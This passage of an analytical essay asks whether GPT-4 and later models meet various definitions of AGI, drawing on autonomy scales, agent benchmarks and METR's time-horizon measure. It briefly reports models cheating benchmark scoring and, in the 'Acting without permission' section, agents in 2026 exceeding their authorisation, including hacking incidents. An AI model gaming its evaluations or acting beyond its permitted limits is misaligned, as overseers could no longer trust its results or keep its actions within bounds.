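| Goertzel, 2014 | pursues varied goals in varied contexts and handles situations quite unlike those its creators anticipated | largely |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | is highly autonomous and outperforms people at most economically valuable work | no |

GPT-4 did well by the definitions that require only breadth and badly by those that include work or independence. Goertzel's 2014 publication contains both kinds. Along with a broad description, it adopts as a practical goal the standard Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, a system that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. GPT-4 couldn't learn a job, and critics who faulted it for that were applying a standard at least as old as most of the others.

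Demski's charge is fair against people who once defined AGI by breadth alone and later asked for more. He says he may be one of them, since in 2014 he "might have been perfectly happy" with a definition that GPT-4 meets. *AGI is Here* relies on a similar recollection. It lists what its author would probably have demanded in 2018 (thinking, planning, achieving goals, and attempting most tasks a person can) and concludes that the models of February 2026 roughly qualify. But people remember their old standards imperfectly, and neither man quotes anything he wrote at the time.

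Marcus's charge isn't much stronger, because the breadth that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe is close to what Goertzel described in 2014. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors say the original understanding of AGI stayed "broadly stable" for many years, but the table doesn't support this. Different people set different criteria for AGI from the beginning, and each side now treats its own as the original.

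### Tasks nobody planned for

Marcus and Davis also dispute that handling unforeseen tasks makes a system generally intelligent. Engineers built graphics processors for video games, and people later used them to train neural networks. The web began as a way to share scientific papers and is now used for shopping. Neither is an AGI, so having unforeseen uses isn't enough to make something one. This is true, but in-context learning is closer to what people mean by intelligence than either example is. Someone has to write a program before a graphics processor can do a new job, whereas GPT-4 needs only a description in plain English.

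A more serious difficulty is that a task the engineers never considered may still appear in the model's training text. OpenAI's staff may never have thought about a certain kind of legal question, yet the text could contain hundreds of examples. Marcus and Davis point out that nobody outside the company knew how many law exams GPT-4 had trained on. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer that researchers have devised tests with novel questions, which memory alone can't solve. Testing therefore has to settle how well GPT-4 did on unfamiliar problems, and its zero for on-the-spot reasoning on the Hendrycks score is some evidence that it did poorly.

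In September 2026 Agüera y Arcas told Musser that he still thinks the argument works, because a model has to learn a lot about the world, as well as grammar, to do the seemingly narrow task of predicting the next word well. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system which masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser notes that human minds aren't like this, because people who lose their language through brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess. This doesn't refute Agüera y Arcas, whose claim is about language models, but it makes fluent speech a poor guide to what else a model can do, as GPT-4's uneven scores had already suggested.

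GPT-4 lost whatever it learned from a prompt when the conversation ended. Many people consider this the decisive gap between GPT-4 and AGI. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a system that learns to solve new problems, and Nilsson wanted one that can learn a job. An apprentice plumber who forgot everything overnight would never learn the job, even if he followed instructions quickly during the day.

Yet an adult who can form no new lasting memories after brain damage may still be able to talk, reason through a puzzle and explain a film she saw twenty years ago. Hardly anyone would say that she has lost her general intelligence. David Duffy, commenting under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, compares language models with patients who have Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and draws the same conclusion. She did spend decades learning before the damage, but GPT-4 also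 did its learning earlier, in training.

The case shows that a person can have general intelligence, in the ordinary sense, without lasting learning, but not that the older definitions of AGI were wrong to require it. The injured woman couldn't learn a new job, but Nilsson was describing a machine worth building, and he could reasonably ask more of it than we ask of a person before we call her intelligent.

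### The random person

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make a bolder claim about performance than Demski does. They say the models perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do in language and that someone can score. Marcus and Davis reply that the models of 2023 couldn't competently multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess, summarize, check whether a claim is true, read a whole book or cross-examine a hostile witness. If even half of these examples are right, the claim that the models can do "pretty much any" such task is false.

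Much of the list doesn't count against Demski's argument, because a random person would fail at the same things. A random person can't cross-examine a hostile witness, and plenty of people don't know the rules of chess. Demski complains that most of the weaknesses he hears about come from comparing GPT-4 with experts, and he is often right. Multiplication is a real exception, because most adults can do it with a pencil. Making things up is another, because a random person asked for court cases on an obscure point will usually say that he doesn't know any, while GPT-4 might well have invented some.

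Demski's claim allows for exceptions because it covers only "most" text tasks, but nobody has a list of all text tasks. GPT-4 would probably beat a random person at nearly all of a thousand short poems on different subjects, and lose at nearly all of a thousand long multiplications. His claim seems true of the requests people usually associate with a chatbot. To test it properly, someone would have to choose and weight the tasks, and those choices could decide the result.

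The length of the tasks a system can finish also matters. A system might do better than most people at every text task that fits into an afternoon, but be unable to finish a project that takes a week. Most people can finish some project of that length, such as planning a wedding, preparing a course or sorting out a dead relative's affairs, and much of that work is reading and writing. Demski dismisses the objection that GPT-4 can't write a coherent series of novels or carry out a big engineering project, because most people can't do that either, but this reasoning doesn't apply to projects that most people can finish.

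If a week-long project counts as one text task, failing it is one failure against thousands of successes, and the system still passes. If we instead weight tasks by the time people spend on them, such projects count for much more and the system may fail. Demski's claim implicitly favours short tasks, because there are so many of them. A system like this would be general across subjects but not across task lengths. I would call it "AGI" only with that qualification, which GPT-4 needed more than this imaginary system does.

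### A label that fits and still misses the point

Vladimir Nesov replied to Demski that calling GPT-4 a human-level AGI is reasonable if we go by what the words mean, but that the category doesn't "cut reality at its joints". He argued that humans matter so much because they are capable of open-ended technological progress, which may include building a superintelligence. Once AI is capable of such progress, history starts to move at the speed of AI instead of the speed of people. Nesov thinks this threshold deserves a name, and that "AGI" is a reasonable one.

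Demski agreed that the distinction is important but preferred to call such a system "transformative AI", which refers to an AI's effects on the world. By then both men agreed that GPT-4 was broad but couldn't advance technology by itself.

The woman who forms no new memories helps show why both have a point. She is generally intelligent, as Demski would say. But a society of people like her could make little technological progress, because nobody would remember yesterday's results unless they had written them down.

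Demski has the better case on the history of the word, at least going by the definitions that require breadth. But Nesov's usage is safer in practice, because many people who hear that AGI has arrived will expect something that changes the world, and a speaker who means only "not narrow" will mislead them. Separate terms for the two ideas would solve this if people used both.

The same difference weakens Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's comparison with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it could run loops and conditional instructions, which gave it a generality that earlier machines lacked. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to look back on the models of 2023 in the same way.

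For computers, though, generality has an exact meaning. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter at Daily Nous, notes that Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can do whatever any other machine of its type can do if given a description of that machine. Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence. With enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that a modern one can, so its shortcomings are matters of speed and size. Nobody has proved anything similar about GPT-4. Its shortcomings might also have been matters of speed and size, or fixing them might have required a new invention, as Marcus and Davis expected.

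### The argument returns in 2026

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all of the University of California San Diego, argued in the journal *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They informally define it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. This requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think we can recognize clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

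According to Erika Johnson, who described the article for the university, they also say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike design, or superhuman ability. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, the middle includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that the best models have reached the middle tier, and point out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

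This doesn't support Musk's claim about GPT-4. GPT-4 got no points for geometry or calculus on the Hendrycks score, so it was nowhere near the middle tier. It met the lowest tier at most, and Chen and his colleagues base their case on more than the lowest tier.

Some critics attacked the definition. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet accuse people who say it requires a body of "anthropocentric bias". If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, their own definition seems to include it. They could answer that "almost all" allows exceptions, but then they need to say which ones. *Turing cycles* (2026) argues more generally that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to Chen and his colleagues' question is yes in one sense and no in another.

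Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, makes three objections to the definition. It is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". It is too broad, because a mere imitation of intelligence would satisfy it, much as fool's gold satisfies the definition "a yellowish metal". It also lists things that follow from intelligence, such as mathematical ability, without defining intelligence itself. Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

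He then argues that computers can only imitate this. He compares them to stage magicians, whose shows aren't magic, however good, because their methods are ordinary tricks. A computer, he says, responds to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, and better programming only yields a better imitation.

If Feser is right, no computer will ever be AGI, GPT-4 included, and GPT-4's test results are irrelevant, good or bad. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already replied to this kind of objection in 2023. They say that if a critic demands that a system pass a test and also work in a certain way, the test should be enough, and if it isn't, somebody should improve it. Their reply assumes that intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, which Feser denies. The magician comparison also has a weakness, because a magician knows how the trick works, while Bergen says of language models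 that "we do not understand why we were successful".

Bergen's remark is also a problem for Vannacci's argument in *AI and the human mind* (2026), a reply in *Nature*. Vannacci argues that we know language models produce their output by statistically predicting tokens, so we don't need to suppose they're intelligent to explain it. With people, we have no such alternative explanation. But we can know that a model predicts tokens without knowing how it predicts the right ones in a difficult proof. And if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent.

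The philosopher Tim Maudlin offers a better argument for looking beyond behaviour. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so it matters what we know about the source of the answers. When a person answers well, we know that a human brain produced the answer, but we have no such background knowledge about a computer. Chen and his colleagues therefore can't simply judge computers by the standards we use for people. But the argument doesn't show that language models are like the table. Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers and still be of manageable size, which assumes that they are unintelligent, the point in dispute.

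Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus offer evidence that others can check. In one experiment they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final classifications often matched. When the evidence was thin or mixed, though, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently even if the input was explicitly marked as uncertain. This matters for the argument from generality because matching answers on ordinary cases can hide a difference that appears in harder ones. The experiment covers only one kind of task, however, and is weak evidence of how later models behave on others.

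Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer whom Musser interviewed, says a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than we do after reading far less than these systems need. Chen and his colleagues answer a similar objection by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a single year. This is a fair answer only if intelligence means what one can do now rather than how well one learns.

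### Banning the word

One way to test whether a dispute is only about a word is to ban the word and see what disagreement remains. Without "AGI", Demski and Nesov would disagree about almost nothing. Demski's dispute with people who required an AGI to write a series of novels would also mostly disappear, since both sides agree that GPT-4 couldn't write one and that few people can.

Marcus still disagrees with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig about how competent the models of 2023 were at ordinary language tasks, which tests can settle. They also disagree about the future. Marcus and Davis thought the field was probably still a few "paradigm shifts" away from its goal, while Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected later models to improve on the existing ones as computers had improved on ENIAC. Neither forecast requires the word "AGI", and they support different decisions about what research to fund.

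Feser's disagreement with Chen and his colleagues also remains, but no performance test will settle it, because it is about whether understanding is anything more than the right kind of behaviour. Even if the word "intelligence" were banned too, they would still disagree about whether a computer can grasp the meaning of a sentence. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes *human-level* systems, which think as well as people do, from *human-like* systems, which think in the way people do. A system can be either without being the other. Demski's claim is about level, while much of the criticism from Maudlin and Feser is about likeness.

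Part of the remaining disagreement is about values. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the lack of an agreed definition does not need fixing, because which kinds of intelligence are worth building is a political and social choice. The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and considers the concept of general intelligence meaningless. That seems too strong, since everyone in this dispute can tell GPT-4 from a chess program, but he is right to distrust a phrase that suggests a single quantity.

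*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* connects the dispute with an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who called some concepts "essentially contested". He meant that competent people will go on disagreeing about how to apply them even when nobody is confused. His examples came from politics, art and morality. People use such concepts to evaluate as well as describe. The concepts have several parts that people can weigh differently, they are open to revision as new cases come up, and the rival users know that others contest them. Two people can agree on every fact about a painting and still disagree about whether it is art, since calling it art is partly praise.

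"AGI" fits much of this description. The concept has many parts, people keep having to reconsider it as new models appear, and a company that says it has built one is claiming an achievement. Gallie also required the rivals to acknowledge a common exemplar, and the paper leaves open whether AGI has one. The human mind is an obvious candidate, since nearly everyone in the dispute measures machines against it.

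Researchers can stipulate a definition of AGI and start measuring, as Hendrycks and his colleagues did, though a stipulated definition can't end an argument about justice. The disagreement over AGI lasts because the word impresses and alarms people, and few will accept someone else's definition of it. If that is right, stronger models won't end the disagreement. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra fits this prediction, though two and a half years is a short time to test it.

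A reader of *AGI is Here* has a simpler explanation of why the argument became harder to settle as the models improved, and compares it to asking which way your house is. The question is easy to answer from across the city, but it stops being useful once you are in the yard or inside, because you can no longer treat the house as a point. Another reader passes on the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison to friends hiking up a mountain into a cloud. They may never agree on when they entered it, but at some stage they should rope themselves together.

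These comparisons explain why "AGI" could be a useful word in 2005, when AI was far from meeting any plausible definition and progress toward one was roughly progress toward all, and why it is much less useful for GPT-4, which met some definitions and was nowhere near meeting others. One reader disagrees and insists that the test is binary, so an AI is narrow if it can't do some computer task that a typical person can. Another answers that even under this rule, people would start making exceptions for failures that seemed unimportant. They would then have to say which failures are important, and many people refuse to excuse an inability to work without supervision.

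## Whether AGI must act on its own

OpenAI also requires autonomy, since the Charter and Kwon's memo both describe AGI as "highly autonomous". OpenAI did not explain the phrase in either document, but autonomy usually means the ability to complete a long task without supervision.

A system can work on its own without being very capable if its task is easy enough. A program that copies figures from one spreadsheet to another every night may run for years without anyone touching it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a preprint that grades systems on the way to AGI, gives this kind of scripted automation a score of 0.95 or more for autonomy. It still places such automation on the bottom level, because it fails as soon as its surroundings change a little.

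Autonomy is different from agency, in the sense of having goals, because an autopilot can hold a course without help even though the pilot chose it. A young child can have many goals and still need help with most of them. Autonomy is also different from consciousness, since an autopilot presumably experiences nothing.

People most often confuse autonomy with permission. A bank may let its software prepare every payment but require a clerk to approve each one. If the bank dropped that rule, the software would run with less supervision but would be no more capable. If a definition of AGI counted permission, a system could oddly stop being AGI just because the company running it added an approval step.

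### The scale from tool to agent

Morris and colleagues left autonomy out of their grid of performance and generality and gave it a scale of its own:

| Level | Who does what | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | a person does everything | sketching with pencil and paper |
| 1. Tool | a person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts | a grammar checker |
| 2. Consultant | AI does a substantial part, but only when a person asks | a language model that summarizes documents |
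| 3. Collaborator | the person and the AI work as equals and agree on goals and tasks | training against a chess program |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, and a person gives feedback or does subtasks | AI that advances scientific discovery |
| 5. Agent | AI works fully autonomously | AI personal assistants, which they thought didn't yet exist in 2023 |

On this scale, GPT-4 was mostly a consultant. But the levels describe how a person works with a system, so the same model can be at level 2 in one use and level 3 in another. Morris and colleagues think that greater ability "unlocks" the higher levels but doesn't oblige anyone to use them. A teacher may want students to work without AI, and a hospital may want a doctor in charge even if the software is better. Law and social acceptance also affect how people use a system, which is one reason Morris and colleagues don't consider use when they rate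 systems.

"Levels of AGI" also keeps capability and autonomy on separate scales because each level of autonomy has its own risks. It associates the consultant level with excessive trust, the expert level with mass unemployment, and the agent level with misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its makers didn't want) and concentrated power. A regulator who knows only how capable a model is can't tell which of these risks to worry about.

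This is a convincing case for leaving permission out of the definition of AGI. But the Charter can also mean that an AGI must be *able* to work alone, whether or not anyone lets it. That reading conflicts with Morris and colleagues much less than the Charter first seems to.

*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) describes three levels of AGI and requires only the highest, "Ultimate AGI", to be able to take a vague goal and improve itself without human intervention. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale* requires even what it calls "Baby AGI" to sustain a project for at least 30 days, which no chatbot of 2023 could do.

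### A system that only answers questions

A system could answer any question as well as a good expert in the subject, yet do nothing between questions and never send an email or run a program. If AGI has to be autonomous, this system would seem to fail, even though it could explain quantum mechanics, draft a contract and find the flaw in a proof. It would be strange to rank it below a mediocre program that can act on its own to book a hotel.

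People could also make the system act on its own with very little effort. They would need a harness, about a page of ordinary code, that gives the system a goal and a record of everything so far, prompts it for the next action, carries out that action, adds the result to the record and repeats. The system itself would not change, and its autonomy would come partly from the harness, so a definition of general intelligence shouldn't depend on whether that code is present.

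But the harness only works if the system is good at deciding what to do next, including after something has gone wrong. Suppose that each step of a task is right with probability $q$, that the steps are independent, and that one wrong step makes the whole task fail. The chance of finishing $n$ steps is then $q^n$. With $q=0.99$, the system finishes about half of all 69-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks, though a user who asks only single questions will find it almost always right. Real workers do better than this formula predicts because they notice and fix their mistakes. An exam made up of separate questions hardly tests that ability.

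One might be imagining either of two systems. The first answers "what next?" questions as well as all the others, so it can already work alone and only lacks a harness. The second answers them badly, so it lacks an ability that nearly every competent adult has, and the claim that it could answer any question was false. Neither is a counterexample to the Charter's definition if "autonomous" means able to work alone in a suitable harness. If the word means actually working alone, the first system is a good counterexample and the definition is too narrow.

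People who want autonomy in the definition usually argue from the demands of paid work. An assignment often lasts for days, with incomplete instructions and a client who changes her mind halfway through. An assistant who needs supervision at every step saves the supervisor little time. Being able to work alone is therefore part of being able to do the job, which supports including it in the definition.

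The other argument for requiring autonomy is that the largest effects and risks come from systems that act. When a system only answers, a person has to carry out each step and can refuse. This is a good reason to track autonomy, but a weaker reason to include it in the definition of AGI. Someone who follows instructions for making a dangerous pathogen can do enormous harm even if the system that wrote them never acts. Much of the open-ended technological progress that Nesov cares about could also come from a system that only answers, with people doing the experiments, although it would move at their speed.

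### GPT-4 with tools

Programmers put GPT-4 into harnesses of this kind soon after its release, so researchers could test how it handled tasks with many steps. One such test was *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark that The Decoder cited against Musk. It has 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer. An easy one is how many patients a certain clinical trial of acne enrolled, according to an American government website. A hard one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The system has to identify the smaller-looking one, find the group of astronauts he trained with, and work out which member spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes. Each question has one short answer, so a program can mark it.

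People answered 92% of the questions in the GAIA benchmark correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools such as web browsing) answered 15%. GPT-4 scored at most 30% on the easiest of the three levels and zero on the hardest, where people took about 17 minutes per question. Even the 15% overstates GPT-4's autonomy, because a person chose the plugins to suit each question. Mialon and colleagues think AGI's arrival depends on systems being as robust as the average person on such questions. But GAIA only requires a system to look things up and work out answers, so it never has to post a comment, upload a file or book a meeting.

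In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI agents could carry out tasks on websites. They built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a shop's management system, and added a map, a calculator and reference works. In one of the 812 tasks they wrote, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locate them on the map, plan an efficient route and write it into a file in the right software project. For tasks like this, the scoring program checks whether the site ended up in the required state, regardless of the steps the agent took.

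The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, and people completed 78.24%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models were bad at exploring and at recovering from failure. *WebATLAS* (2025) points out that many of the tasks can't be done at all. Removing those tasks would probably raise both scores, but it seems very unlikely to close the 64-point gap.

Scores on GAIA rose a great deal in two years. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, scored 64.8% on 165 of the questions in one harness and 57.6% in another. The higher-scoring run also used a higher reasoning setting, so the harness may not explain the whole difference. That run cost $666, while the lower-scoring one cost $1,686.

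### How METR estimates a time horizon

GAIA and WebArena consist mostly of short tasks, and a percentage on either doesn't tell an employer how long a job the system can handle. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that does, at least for software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the 50% time horizon, the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

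1. METR pays skilled people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates. The current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. A program scores the result, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring.
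3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the human time $t$, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the chance is one half. For 80% success, $(t/h)^{\beta}$ has to equal one quarter, so if $\beta$ is 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. For 99% success it would be only a ninety-ninth. On such a curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. This is an illustration rather than a measurement. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and depend too much on the method.

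In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the original GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. METR gets the interval by repeating the calculation on many random resamplings of the tasks and runs.

A model's horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks on average, but its chances vary from task to task. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

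The figures also help answer the objection that autonomy belongs to the harness. When METR changed its harness but kept the tasks the same, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. In either harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was at least thirteen times as long as GPT-4o's, so the horizon seems to depend mostly on the model. However, METR chose both harnesses, and a much better one might make more difference. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, attributes a lot of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification tools and harnesses.

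### From minutes to hours

Horizons have grown enormously since GPT-4:

| Model | Released or tested | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | roughly 16 hours or more | beyond the reliable range |

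The first two rows are METR's values from January. The figures for Opus 4.6 are from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The figure for Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, is from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR had little evidence of where the model's limit was. In January, METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed people on just five of them. David Rein of METR told readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. METR (2026) also reported in March that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

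Equal multiples on this scale aren't equal improvements either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was at the start of this easier range, so the growth since then looks somewhat more impressive than it was.

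Even if METR's time horizon were precise, it would be measured on unusually tidy tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real jobs that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely short, and few mistakes have serious consequences. People need autonomy at work in large part because they have to deal with surprises, colleagues and serious mistakes, so the horizon leaves out much of what the Charter's condition seems to be about.

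OpenAI has published figures on agents doing real work in its own research. In the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a person had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

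OpenAI updated the figures in November. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents now finish 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involve writing software for running finished models. OpenAI's researchers still have to watch them closely, because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

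If success falls steadily with task length, these agents' success rate drops to 50% at around two hours, far below the horizons in the table. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the limit for 80% success at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks, after allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and about 9 minutes for Google's. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long. Much of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference leaves a factor of three or four, so Naam is right that the benchmark overstates how long these systems can work unaided in a real company.

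METR has since moved towards less tidy tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff also asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. An unsupervised worker has to judge whether a piece of work is worth doing, and on this evidence the models still can't be relied on for that.

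The Charter gives no threshold for "highly" autonomous, but an employee who finished only a third of her half-day assignments unaided would hardly qualify. The comparison is a little unfair because junior researchers also ask for help, and we would need to know how often. Still, GPT-4 clearly did not meet this condition, and the agents of late 2026 meet it for some kinds of work but not others.

### Acting without permission

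In 2026, AI agents repeatedly went beyond what people had authorised. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* mentions several high-profile hacking incidents among the results. These agents, at least, may seem to have been autonomous.

An agent that breaks into a computer system without direction is autonomous in one sense. The task takes many steps, some of which fail, so the agent has to keep going and work around obstacles. Its success is evidence of the ability the Charter requires, though only in one field. The lack of permission adds nothing to that evidence. An agent that carried out the same attack in an authorised security test would be just as autonomous, and even a simple faulty program can exceed its authority by deleting the wrong folder. An employer who wants to leave a system alone with a job also needs to know that it will stay within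 the job, and an agent that ignores its limits is worse in that respect. Such a system could count as an AGI even if there were excellent reasons not to run it.

### Making a million dollars

Mustafa Suleyman's test measures what a system gets done, which avoids arguments about harnesses and horizons. In the version he published in *MIT Technology Review* in 2023, the system has to make $1 million on a retail web platform, so it would have to research and design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. Suleyman allows a person to approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the papers, so he too separates autonomy from permission. He meant the test to mark a stage before AGI that he calls "artificial capable intelligence".

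The task has many of the features that METR's tasks lack, such as other people, limited money and mistakes with consequences. GPT-4, which failed most errands on an imitation shopping site, had no realistic chance of passing. But the test does not separate skill from luck. In a fair casino, a gambler with no skill can have up to a 10% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million. The retail rule excludes casinos, but a product can also become popular by chance. Three successes out of three would be much better evidence, since three fair gambles would all succeed at most one time in a thousand. The test is also too hard to be a minimum for general intelligence, because most people would fail it.

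Jensen Huang accepted a looser standard on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026. Fridman asked about an AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang replied that AGI had already been achieved. He noted that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. An agent might make a simple app that a huge number of people used briefly, and the business could then fold. He put the chance of a hundred thousand such agents building Nvidia at zero.

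Huang's version sets a higher sum than Suleyman's but is easier to satisfy because it doesn't limit the number of attempts. If a million agents each release an app with a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one hit is about 63%, even if none of the agents can run a business. Building Nvidia took decades of decisions that depended on earlier ones, so Huang's estimate of the agents' chance of doing that better indicates how autonomous he thinks they are.

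## Whether AGI must solve new problems

Kwon also expected an AGI to find new solutions to longstanding challenges. People often shorten this to "novel problem-solving", but that phrase covers both adaptation and discovery, and Kwon was asking for discovery. A woman who moves into a flat with an unfamiliar cooker and works out how to make dinner on it shows adaptation, because the problem is new to her but other people know the answer or could easily find it. Finding a cure for Alzheimer's disease would be discovery, because nobody has solved that problem before.

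A definition of "human-level" AI can reasonably require adaptation, which almost every adult does all the time. If it also requires major discoveries, which almost no one ever makes, nearly every human being falls below the human level. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem more than 350 years after it was stated, and nobody concluded that the mathematicians who had failed to prove it lacked general intelligence. Judging a machine against the discoveries of humanity as a whole would make it compete with everyone who ever worked on a problem, which is a far higher standard than matching one person.

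Discovery fits better in a definition like the Charter's, which requires AGI to outperform people. It is also close to Nesov's concern with open-ended technological progress, which consists largely of discoveries.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The best-known definition based on adaptation comes from François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, who published *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019. He argued that skill is a poor sign of intelligence because engineers can buy it. They can make a program good at chess by writing in what people know about chess, or by having it play millions of practice games, and neither tells us how well it would learn anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If we leave out his weights for the value of each task and the likelihood of each course of practice, his formula is roughly

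$$\text{intelligence}=\text{average over tasks of }\;\frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Generalization difficulty is how far the system has to go beyond what its practice covered. If the best method for the practice cases also works on the test, the difficulty is zero. Priors are the information about the task that the system had before it started practicing. Experience is the relevant new information it got from practice, so a thousand copies of one example count only once.

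Suppose systems A and B become equally good at the same game, which is equally difficult for both. If priors and experience add up to 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, A is four times as intelligent on that task by Chollet's measure. Chollet divides by this sum to separate what a system works out for itself from what it was given.

Chen and his colleagues' point about the slow chess master holds for the game both systems have learned. But if the rules change, system A will probably play well again sooner, and "general" intelligence is supposed to help with tasks one hasn't practised.

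Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, though. Chollet measures its quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that would perform the task, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can find that length. Outsiders also can't tell how much experience GPT-4 got from its training text.

### GPT-4 and the coloured grids

As a practical substitute, Chollet made a set of 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. They require only what he calls core knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that a patch of colour can be an object. This restriction is meant to give people and machines roughly equal prior knowledge.

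Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and then a new "before" grid. The solver has to infer the rule and produce the "after" grid exactly. In one puzzle, green squares form lines on a black background, and some lines close into loops. In each "after" grid, the black squares inside the loops have turned yellow, and everything else is the same. Most people see the rule within seconds, without being told to look for loops.

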